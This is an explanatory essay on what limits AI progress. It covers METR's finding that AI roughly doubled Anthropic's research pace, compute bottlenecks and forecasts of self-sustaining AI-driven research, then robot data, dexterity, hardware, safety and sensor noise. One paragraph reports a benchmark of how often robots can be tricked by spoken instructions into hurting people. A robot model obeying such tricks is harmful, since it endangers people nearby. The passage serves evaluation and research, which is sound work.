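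METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If so, without AI Anthropic would have moved about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one named hiring as probably the biggest factor. So far AI mostly assists people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

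According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck to AI research over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, omits the time limit and adds that METR observed no strong diminishing returns. With the time limit, the finding is a forecast for about twelve months at one company and gives little reason to expect research to be free of bottlenecks in 2029. It also concerns only the pace of research, so it leaves open whether some ability is out of reach altogether.

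Outsiders can't check the finding, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material included details of possible bottlenecks, estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it was taking out confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

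METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised the redactions. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Investors might welcome fast progress but regulators might not, so it is unclear which answer would have suited the company.

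Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

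### Did AI cause the acceleration?

nostalgebraist's comparison of companies, which traces both OpenAI's speed-up in 2024 and Anthropic's a year later to reinforcement learning for reasoning, suggests a rival explanation. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough at the time. If AI assistance had added a second doubling on top of the one from reinforcement learning, the best models would now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024. They aren't, because each company has sped up only once.

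METR's lower figure for all developers fits this explanation. If OpenAI had already sped up in 2024, including its models raises the earlier pace and makes the later change look smaller. METR also suggests the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR and nostalgebraist disagree less than they seem to, because METR already accepts that something besides AI helped in late 2025. They still disagree about why Anthropic's models have kept up the faster pace since then. A new training method should make the curve steeper once, whereas research by ever better AI should keep making it steeper. One year of noisy scores isn't enough to tell which is happening. METR's reasons for favouring AI as the explanation are redacted, so nostalgebraist's explanation is reasonable for anyone with only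 the public evidence.

### Experiments need computers

An idea for a better training method is of little use until somebody tests it, and tests use a lot of computing power. If AI supplies far more ideas and code but the number of chips stays the same, experiments may have to wait for computing time.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra research labour a doubled pace implies:

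- A model's ability depends on its training compute as well as its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
- Suppose labour and computing for experiments matter equally. The rate of improvement then rises with the square root of labour, so labour must increase four- to ninefold.
- Faster research also uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at roughly tenfold.

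Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls, estimating on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. But they voted with emoji, and METR treats the result as very loose evidence. People also misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had been 20% faster.

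Cotra's square root assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of computing, for example by designing experiments that need less of it or catching bugs before a run starts. The table compares this with a stricter formula, 2 / (1/*labour* + 1/*computing*), in which each input is nearly useless without the other. Computing stays at 1 throughout.

| Research labour | Progress, square-root formula | Progress, stricter formula |
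|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 2.00 |

Under the stricter formula, no amount of AI labour can make research more than twice as fast. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to test which kind of formula is closer to the truth. One version of their model found that labour could easily replace computing. Another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments that the largest models require, found that the two have to be used together. Because the data cover only four companies and the two versions disagree, the results do little to show which kind of formula is right.

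Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's result rules out the strictest views of computing as a bottleneck. Extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of progress, while by his account the growth of computing has not accelerated. If computing were a hard bottleneck, most of that labour would have been wasted. But Davidson thinks computing could still become a bottleneck later, and that this was always the more plausible worry. He also suggests that many new algorithms may help only at very large scale. Researchers could then neither find nor use them without bigger training runs, however many ideas they had.

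His inference depends on how much computing Anthropic's experiments used. METR excluded faster growth in training compute as a cause, but testing ideas also takes computing. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company has good reason to give its researchers more computing when they suddenly have more ideas to test. In Tadepalli's formula, progress equals labour<sup>0.55</sup> × computing<sup>0.45</sup>. If both inputs rise 2.5-fold, so does progress, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Fifty-five per cent of METR's 80% is 44%, so AI would be directly responsible for less than half of the acceleration. With computing unchanged, labour would have had to rise more than fivefold for the same result.

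The source of the gain matters for a forecast, even though one could still credit AI with all of it, since the extra computers would have been of little use without the extra ideas. Progress that comes from extra labour can continue without more chips, but progress that needs more experiments can grow only as fast as Anthropic obtains chips. Anthropic has not published how much computing its experiments use. It also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached a conclusion.

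### How much time agents save

The labour that AI adds depends partly on how often agents finish tasks without help, but the time saved can be smaller than the success rate suggests. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher has spent that half hour and still has to do the task.

| Success rate | Average time per task | Speed-up |
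|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.8 hours | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 hours | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 1.1 hours | 2.7 times |
| 95% | 39 minutes | 4.6 times |

If agents succeeded at 80% of the tasks in one half of a project and 25% in the other half, the project would go only about 1.6 times as fast, because the slow half would take up most of the time. The speedup grows faster as success rates approach 100%.

The calculations leave out some of AI's value. Agents can work at night, run many attempts at once and try things that nobody would have bothered with. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. But a success rate measured in a real company could overstate what agents can do, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably keep many of those they expect an agent to fail.

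### Can the feedback sustain itself?

AI could speed up research a good deal without setting off a lasting acceleration. Ramez Naam, a writer who foresaw the collapse in the price of solar power, expects very rapid progress but no explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) argues that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He thinks impressive gains in AI's ability bring much smaller gains in real research, which is harder than benchmark tasks. Each further step also takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace.

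Bloom and colleagues' evidence broadly supports this argument, but Naam's multiple is much less certain. His chart of the feedback's strength uses Cunningham and colleagues' model, yet their own figures of 9% and 15% imply a shortfall of only about 1.7 times. The model's result therefore depends mostly on its inputs, and the companies have the best data on those. Naam asks for better data and warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

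Naam also wrote in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, weakens that point. As Mowshowitz notes, the scores of public models could be read as one model jumping ahead while the trend stayed the same, but the unreleased models make that reading hard to maintain. Even so, a pace that doubles once and then holds steady would not be runaway acceleration.

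Davidson breaks the feedback into three links. A model with a higher ECI score gives a company more research labour, more labour increases its total research effort, and more effort raises the next model's score. After reading METR's report, he thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. He is less sure about the second, because of computing. He thinks the third is a little stronger, since methods such as reinforcement learning made progress easier. Anyone who doubts that AI supplied much labour, as nostalgebraist does, has to attribute more of the faster progress to the third link.

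Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "still could go either way". He is much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, and expects this would make progress two to three times faster even if the feedback then faded. Cotra's simplest extrapolation, in which each speed-up causes the next, reaches superintelligence within a year. The two forecasts start from the same report and differ mainly in whether the speed-up compounds.

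Any acceleration might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become very good at improving training algorithms, where a computer can score each attempt, without improving as much at other valuable work. The ECI and similar scores might then rise steeply while jobs that depend on scarce data or experience that is slow to gain change at closer to the old pace.

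## What keeps robots from general physical work?

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could take an intelligence test or play checkers like an adult, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This pattern, known as Moravec's paradox, still describes 2026 fairly well. AI has helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, while one of the best robot models succeeds about half the time at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

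Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had to perceive and move for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection removed the ones that did it badly. The sensory and motor parts of the human brain are therefore large and highly refined, and people use them without noticing any effort. Moravec guessed that abstract thought was less than 100,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have improved it much. Mathematics feels hard because people are bad at it, so a machine can outperform them without being very good.

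This explains why mathematics has been easier to automate than housework, but it explains differences among physical skills less well. Robots now cross rough ground and do backflips but have trouble screwing in a light bulb. If older skills were harder to reproduce, walking would be harder than handiwork, since animals have walked on land for more than 350 million years and toolmaking is only a few million years old. How easily engineers can simulate a skill or collect examples of it is a better predictor of whether robots can do it.

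Robots are short of data and good hands. The language models that reason best now take far more computing to train than the controllers that make robots walk, so accounts of Moravec's paradox based on computing power are out of date. One example is Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs*, an article for the chip designer Arm, which describes reasoning as needing minimal computation and basic sensorimotor skills as needing a great deal.

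### How a model learns to move a robot

Many of the newest robots run a vision-language-action model (VLA), which Google DeepMind (2025) describes as a model that turns visual information and instructions into motor commands. Developers typically build one as follows:

- They start with a model trained on images and text from the web. It can already recognise a towel and make sense of "fold the towel".
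- A person guides the robot through the task by remote control, often hundreds of times. A computer records the camera images, the angle of every joint and the commands the person gave.
- The model receives one recorded moment and predicts the commands for the next second or so. The training procedure compares them with the person's commands and adjusts the model's weights to shrink the difference.
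- When the robot works alone, it carries out part of the predicted movement, takes new pictures and predicts again.

The simplest measure of the difference is the squared error. If the person turned a joint to 30 degrees and the model predicted 32, the squared error is 2<sup>2</sup>, or 4. This measure causes trouble when there are two good ways to do something. Suppose half the demonstrations pass 10 degrees to the left of a cup and half pass 10 degrees to the right. Going straight ahead gives an average squared error of 100, and choosing either side gives 200, so training favours driving the hand into the cup. Many developers avoid this by training the model to turn random noise into a plausible movement in several small steps, as image generators do with pictures. Different noise then leads to different movements, each passing the cup on one side or the other.

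Robots trained by imitation also struggle to recover from mistakes, and more of the same demonstrations may not fix this. Skilled operators rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. Suppose a task has 300 steps, and at each step the robot has a 0.1% chance of slipping into a situation that no demonstration covers. If it then gets every later step wrong, it will get an average of 41 steps wrong per attempt, compared with 0.3 if it can recover immediately.

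Operators can supply the missing examples by taking over when the robot struggles. The robot can also practise on its own through reinforcement learning. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company in San Francisco, combined the two methods in *A VLA That Learns From Experience* (2025). On some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, the robot did more than twice as much work per hour and failed about half as often.

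### The 100,000-year data gap

In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg gave the best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train current vision-language models. The largest set of robot demonstrations reported at the time held about one year of data.

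The text side of the estimate is easy to reproduce. A training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about 11 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute and would need 47 billion minutes, or about 90,000 years without sleep, to read them all. Since the robot recordings had taken slightly less than a year to collect, Goldberg joked that a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years at that rate.

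The rate has not stayed the same. A hundred thousand years of data is 876 million hours. Paying people $20 an hour to produce that much would cost $17.5 billion, or perhaps $50 billion including the time spent resetting the scene and the attempts that have to be discarded. About 30,000 robots could record it in five years if each ran for 6,000 hours a year. That is a huge project, but even $50 billion is less than a quarter of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. Money can therefore narrow the data gap, at least if the people who collect the data can find enough different things for the robots to do.

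Nobody knows whether robots need close to 100,000 years of training data. A VLA starts from a model that has already learned from the web what a cup is, so it mainly has to learn how to move. An hour of folding towels may also teach a robot much more or much less than an hour of reading teaches a language model. Goldberg's figure is best taken as a sign of how far apart the two fields were in 2025. It is a poor basis for predicting when general-purpose robots will arrive.

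### Four sources of robot data

| Source | Amount in Goldberg's account | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operation | About 1 year in the largest set | Slow, and needs skilled people |
| Video of people | About 35,000 years on YouTube | No exact movements or forces |
| Simulation | No fixed limit | Gets contact between objects wrong |
| Robots in service | 22 years at one company | Narrow range of tasks |

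Remote operation gives the cleanest data because the computer records exactly what each joint did. But the robot can learn only what the operator can do through the controls. Operators usually feel little or nothing of what the robot touches, and many can only open and close its fingers.

Video is plentiful, but it doesn't contain the robot commands that a VLA has to predict. A program must first work out from a flat picture how the hand moved in three dimensions. Its estimate can easily be a centimetre off, and the hand often hides its contact with the object. Goldberg doesn't expect a precise general solution in the foreseeable future. Companies can avoid part of the problem by recording new video with known camera positions or with trackers on people's hands. Tesla, for example, has workers wear helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while they do chores.

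Simulation lets thousands of virtual robots practise at once, and it works well for flying and walking. The gap between simulation and reality is much worse for handling objects. Suppose a robot lifts a full glass weighing 0.4 kilograms by squeezing it between two fingers. Friction must support 3.9 newtons of weight, so each finger has to press with at least 3.9/(2μ) newtons, where μ is the coefficient of friction. If μ is 0.5 in the simulation, a grip of 4 newtons is enough. If the real glass is wet and μ is 0.3, each finger has to press with 6.5 newtons, so a robot that learned to use 4 newtons drops the glass.

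Engineers vary friction, weight and other properties at random during simulated training, so that the robot learns movements that work across the whole range. Always squeezing harder wouldn't work, because it would crush a paper cup. Random variation compensates for errors in the simulator's values for these properties, but it doesn't help much when the simulator leaves something out, such as the way a fingertip bulges around an edge. Goldberg writes that researchers regard accurate simulation of manipulation as a grand challenge. More computing and better measurements should narrow the gap between simulation and reality, and no known law of physics prevents it from closing, so this too is a bottleneck.

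Goldberg prefers to deploy robots on a narrow job and collect data while they bring in revenue. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. Ambi combined learned models with conventional engineering, such as geometric motion planning. A fleet of 10,000 robots working round the clock would record 100,000 years of data in a decade. However, data from sorting packages would be of very little use for teaching robots to make beds, so robots would have to spread gradually into neighbouring jobs. Goldberg has a financial interest in this approach because his company sells such machines.

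### What more data buys

Language-model developers could justify large training runs because scaling laws let them roughly predict the results. Robotics had no comparable laws until recently, and the ones it has now are less precise.

For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and tested the resulting models more than 15,000 times on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power of the number of objects and places in the training data. Adding variety helped much more than adding demonstrations in the same room, which hardly improved performance once the robot had seen enough of them. Using this finding, four people gathered enough data in one afternoon for a model to succeed about 90% of the time at each of two tasks in unfamiliar places.

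Physical Intelligence found a similar result for whole rooms. For *π0.5* (2025), it combined about 400 hours of recordings of mobile robots doing chores in around 100 homes with data from other robots and the web. Performance in new homes kept rising as the company trained on data from more homes. With about 100 training homes, the robot did nearly as well as one trained in the test home.

Later datasets were much larger. Generalist AI, another robotics company, trained *GEN-0* (2025) on 270,000 hours of real manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. The error in predicting the next movement fell along a power law as the data grew, but only in large enough models. Models with one billion parameters stopped improving, while those with seven billion continued to improve. *EgoScale* (2026), a study led by Nvidia researchers, used 20,854 hours of video from cameras that people wore. Its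 prediction error also fell steadily with more video, and the video raised the average success rate of a robot with a many-jointed hand by 54%.

The highest success rates come from *GEN-1* (2026), which Generalist AI trained on more than half a million hours of data, mostly from people wearing recording devices on their hands. After about one hour of robot data for each task, it succeeded 99% of the time on average, compared with 64% for earlier models. The company chose the tasks, which were simple and repetitive, such as folding boxes and packing phones.

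| Work | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | One afternoon of collecting by four people | About 90% in new places, on two tasks |
| *π0.5* | About 400 hours in homes, plus other data | Nearly as good in a new home as after training there |
| *EgoScale* | 20,854 hours of human video | Average success rate up by 54% |
| *GEN-0* | 270,000 hours | Prediction error falls along a power law |
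| *GEN-1* | Over 500,000 hours, plus 1 hour per task | 99% on average, on simple tasks |

Half a million hours is 57 years, close to the 54 years it would take to read GPT-2's training text of about 9 billion tokens nonstop. GPT-2 wrote fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at almost everything else. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that robotics is still at an early stage of scaling up its data and that nobody has yet tested whether the gains from more data level off.

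These studies also show diminishing returns. If a robot's failure rate were inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, cutting failures from 4% to 0.4% would take 100 times as much data. A company could pay for such an increase once or twice, but to get from a good demonstration to the reliability of factory machinery, it would probably also need robots that learn by practising, as in Physical Intelligence's espresso experiment.

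### Can a robot learn dexterity without touch?

In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Rodney Brooks argues that most humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data, so collecting more will not help. He bases this on how machine learning succeeded in other fields. Before passing a microphone signal to a speech recognition system, engineers cut it into short frames and split each frame into frequency bands, using methods that telephone companies developed to preserve what listeners need. Image recognition relied on convolutional networks, whose design borrows from the visual cortex. Language models receive text already divided into tokens.

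In each case people had long known how to record, store and transmit the signal, and which parts of it to keep. Nobody has comparable methods for touch. Brooks concludes that a learning system trained on video won't get the information it needs, because touch is central to how people use their hands.

In work by the physiologist Roland Johansson, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensitive touch receptors, with around 1,000 in each fingertip. Some respond to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so a person can tighten their grip before they could see the object move.

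Brooks also doubts that companies are teaching robots the right kind of thing. A VLA maps what the robot senses now to what it should do now, but people seem to follow a plan, such as "find the edge, then lift", and use touch to adjust it as they go.

Readers of Brooks's essay objected that the numbed woman had lost a sense she had always relied on and had no time to learn another way, while a robot that had never had touch might learn to use other signals from the start. One reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from that of a factory worker or a nurse, and that she could not find the right object in an unseen pocket of a bag, as he does. Another reader recalled that sceptics once thought machines couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits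 that language models surprised him on that point.

A stronger reply to Brooks came from Benjie Holson, his colleague at Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots. In 2025 Holson drew up a "humanoid Olympics" of fifteen chores that an eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off a hand, partly to show what robots without touch couldn't manage. Robots did many of them within months. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson says he "wildly underestimated what's possible with vision-only and simple manipulators". He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need force sensing, but Physical Intelligence did both with cameras and more training demonstrations.

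This refutes the broad form of Brooks's claim, that current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all, at any speed. Two of the tasks that seemed to need touch turned out not to need it. Cameras can replace more of touch than he allowed. A wrist camera can show a key stopping at the edge of a lock or a towel stretching. A joint that lags behind its command also shows that something is resisting it.

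But a camera can't see what a hand is doing inside a pocket. A robot relying on vision also reacts late, because an object has to move visibly before the robot can respond. Brooks's argument still holds for jobs in which the hand works out of sight or has to stop a slip almost immediately, such as feeding cables behind a dashboard or lifting a frail person out of bed. It is unclear how much paid work that includes.

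Researchers have begun to work on one bottleneck, the lack of touch data. Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT built a glove with a robot hand attached about 10 centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's movements while sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches, and the wearer feels some of the resistance in the joints. A group could produce a large touch dataset this way without a new scientific discovery, but it would need touch sensors durable enough for the work. There is also no agreed format that would let one robot learn from another's recordings.

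### Hands, motors and gears

Even with a perfect model, a robot would need a durable hand. According to Brooks, nobody has yet made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial use. Heinrich Ernst, a student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm stacking blocks in 1961. The most common gripper in industry, two parallel fingers that open and close, dates from the mid-1960s, and Brooks reports that one German company, Schunk, sells over 1,000 varieties of it. Suction cups are the main alternative, and shippers now use soft packages partly because suction cups can lift them.

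Motors are part of the difficulty. A small electric motor is efficient when it spins fast with little force, but a finger has to move slowly with a lot of force, so engineers put gears between them. A 100-to-1 gearbox multiplies the force by about 100, but the motor has to turn 100 times for each turn of the joint. Because the energy of a spinning part rises with the square of its speed, the gearbox also makes the motor 100<sup>2</sup>, or 10,000, times as hard to accelerate by pushing on the finger. When the finger hits a table, the gear teeth absorb the shock. Friction in the gears also masks small contact forces, so the motor is a poor substitute for a touch sensor.

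Designers can move the motors into the forearm and pull the fingers with cables, as human tendons do, but cables stretch and fray. Alternatively, they can use bigger motors with less gearing, but these are heavy and run hot.

Wear adds up quickly in heavy use. Ambi's figures imply that a machine handles one package about every seven seconds, or some 12,500 a day if it never stops. At that rate, a hand that survived a million grasps would wear out in 80 days. If a replacement cost $5,000, the hand alone would cost more than $60 a day. That might still be acceptable in a country where a worker costs several times as much per shift. In a home, where a robot might make 500 grasps a day, the same hand would last more than five years.

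Cheaper robot hands would help, but mechanical parts don't improve the way chips do. A transistor can shrink because it only has to represent a 0 or a 1, whereas an arm that lifts a 10-kilogram box has to stay strong enough to hold it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's guess that today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be to lift what a person lifts, and that prices might therefore eventually fall to about a quarter of today's level. Mass production could lower prices further, but not without limit.

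The human hand shows that a strong, sensitive and durable hand is physically possible, although human skin and tendons repair themselves and robot hands don't. Making durable robot fingers is therefore an engineering bottleneck, and whether worn fingers can simply be replaced depends on the cost.

### How long a battery lasts

A robot's running time is the energy in its battery divided by the power it draws. In 2022 Tesla presented a humanoid robot with a 2.3-kilowatt-hour battery. The robot drew about 100 watts when sitting and 500 watts when walking briskly. The table adds two assumed levels of effort and shows the battery weight needed for an eight-hour shift at each level, at 200 watt-hours per kilogram.

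| Activity | Power (watts) | Hours from 2.3 kWh | Pack for 8 hours (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 100 | 23 | 4 |
| Light work (assumed) | 300 | 7.7 | 12 |
| Brisk walking | 500 | 4.6 | 20 |
| Heavy work (assumed) | 1,000 | 2.3 | 40 |

A bigger battery only partly solves the problem, because the robot uses more power to carry it. Human body fat stores about 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, roughly fifty times as much as the robot's battery pack, although muscles waste more of the energy than motors do.

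In a factory, batteries are mostly a matter of cost. A robot can swap packs in a few minutes or charge during breaks, and one that stays at a bench can use a cable. If a pack lasts four hours and takes two hours to charge, two packs can keep a robot working all day. Batteries limit robots more when they work far from a socket, as in forestry or disaster rescue.

### Safety near people

A wheeled machine can usually stop safely by cutting its power, but a walking robot that loses power falls over and may hit someone. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized walking robot. A robot that is losing its balance also pumps energy into its legs to recover, and may swing them hard into anything nearby.

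A humanoid robot's size greatly affects how much harm it can do. Doubling every length multiplies the volume, and so the mass, by eight. Brooks concludes that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. A fall releases sixteen times the energy, because the body also drops twice as far. A 70-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 0.9 metres up releases about 620 joules when it falls flat, while a half-sized copy would weigh just under 9 kilograms and release 39 joules.

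The energy of a fall is close to a technical barrier in one narrow sense, because no software can make 70 kilograms of metal fall gently once it has lost its balance. But engineers can make the robot lighter, pad it, have it crouch as it falls, or give it wheels and a low centre of mass. Brooks expects that within fifteen years most humanoids will have wheels, and that people will still call them humanoids.

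Until robots can work safely near people, companies can keep the two apart. In a reply to Brooks's essay, a representative of Agility Robotics, which makes the walking robot Digit, pointed out that fenced work areas are already normal for industrial robots. In 2025 the company planned to have, within 24 months, a robot that could safely leave its fenced area. Brooks, who had once stood too close to a Digit when it fell, doubted it would happen that soon. Fences would not work in a nursing home, where a robot would have to touch people to do its job.

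People can also trick a robot that obeys spoken instructions into hurting someone. Google DeepMind released a test of resistance to such tricks in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026). The company's Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5% of the attempts. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) gives 82% for the previous robotics model, so the share of successful tricks fell from 18% to 0.5%. But a high score on a published set of prompts is weak evidence that a model will resist the new ones attackers keep inventing.

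### What 96% means on a production line

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced its newest vision-language-action (VLA) model. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) calls it the company's most capable VLA, and Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, advertises "human-level dexterity" with hands that can move in 22 independent ways. The company tested the model on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates for three of them.

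| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking a hanging mug down and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Brushing rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are big improvements, but most adults would succeed nearly every time, so "human-level dexterity" describes the joints of the hand better than what the robot can do with it. A robot that succeeds at each task 75% of the time would complete four in a row only 32% of the time.

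The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, had uneven skills a few months earlier. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced it in July as controlling a robot "from feet to fingertips". humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the robot unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time but screwed one in only 36% of the time. Screwing a bulb in requires lining up the threads, and a small error in angle makes the attempt fail. The robot picked things up from a shelf 76% of the time but from the floor only 46%, because it had to keep its balance while bending down.

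The July tests also included a dustpan task with a success rate of 32%, but the table lists 0% for the earlier model. The robot hands, the task or the scoring may have differed, so outsiders can't combine the two sets of figures to show a trend.

The most important result in the November announcement came from Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. One Gemini model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%.

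If the robot handled one bracket a minute, it would make 480 picks in an eight-hour shift, and at a 96% success rate about 19 would fail. If a worker needed two minutes to fix each failure, that would take 38 minutes a shift, so one person could look after perhaps a dozen robots. This could already be worth paying for, provided that the line can wait and the robot detects its failures, since an undetected wrong bracket could end up in a car.

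This calculation treats the 96% as a rate per bracket, but Google DeepMind hasn't explained what it counted as one success. Suppose each container holds ten brackets:

| What counts as one success | Failed picks in 480 | Containers filled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One bracket in the right place | 19 | 66% |
| One container of ten brackets, all correct | about 2 | 96% |

The company also hasn't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving, as 凤凰网科技 points out. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be from 87% to 99%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the range would be about 95% to 97%. It is also unclear whether a bracket that the robot dropped and picked up again counted as a success.

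Ambi's package sorters, which do paid work, offer a rough comparison. Goldberg writes that they drop a package a few times an hour. At about 500 packages an hour, three drops would mean a success rate of 99.4%. If Apollo 2's 96% refers to single brackets, it failed more than six times as often. But Ambi designed its machines for one job, while Apollo 2 is a general-purpose robot that had only recently learned the bracket task.

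According to Jeff Cardenas, the chief executive of Apptronik, a few weeks of additional training improved the results considerably, and performance fell only slightly on the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The small drop is encouraging, because many robots that work in a laboratory fail elsewhere. But needing a few weeks of training for each new job is a serious drawback in work like plumbing, where the job changes every day, though a factory can justify it with years of identical work. The pilot also provides little evidence about general physical work, because sorting brackets in a known place is a much narrower task.

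### Language models as robot controllers

Since robot data is scarce, some researchers use general-purpose language models to control robots directly. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. With so few episodes, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 70%, and in simulation it did not have to cope with worn gears or inaccurate friction estimates, as it would on a real robot. Still, this is a high score for a model not designed to control robots.

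Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, found that language models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they supervise a controller that has already learned to walk or grasp, and they can then complete real navigation and manipulation tasks. Newer models are considerably better at this than older ones. Anthropic concludes that today's leading models can't control a humanoid without such a controller, so somebody still has to collect the movement data or build the simulator needed to train one.

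Speed is another obstacle. *Robot-Use Agents*, an article hosted by MIT, notes that language models reason slowly and that internet connections add further delay. A dropped cup hits the floor in less than half a second, so a model that takes two seconds to choose a command can't catch it. Developers can largely avoid this problem by dividing the work. A small, fast controller on the robot adjusts its balance and grip many times a second, while a larger model decides every few seconds what to do next. The larger model can then use what it learned from text, but the robot's dexterity will depend on the small controller.

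## What limits sensors and networks of sensors?

A robot's controller can respond only to what its sensors detect. Physicists understand the limits on detection very well and can calculate many of them before anyone builds the sensor. Some limits apply to any sensor of a given size, while others apply only to one way of measuring. Experimenters have got past one of the most famous limits of the second kind.

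### Photon noise

A camera pixel counts the photons, or particles of light, that reach it during an exposure. Photons arrive at random, so the count varies from one exposure to the next even under steady light. If the average count is *N*, it typically varies by √*N*. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore *N*/√*N*, or √*N*, as *Instrument-limited pixel-level SNR bounds from optical throughput* (2025) explains.

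| Average photons per pixel | Typical variation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

A camera needs four times as much light to double its signal-to-noise ratio. Better electronics can't remove the random variation in photon arrivals, because it is in the light itself. According to *Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020), even a sensor that added no noise of its own would produce a noisy image. If a pixel already records 70% of the photons that reach it, a pixel that recorded all of them would improve the ratio by a factor of only 1.2.

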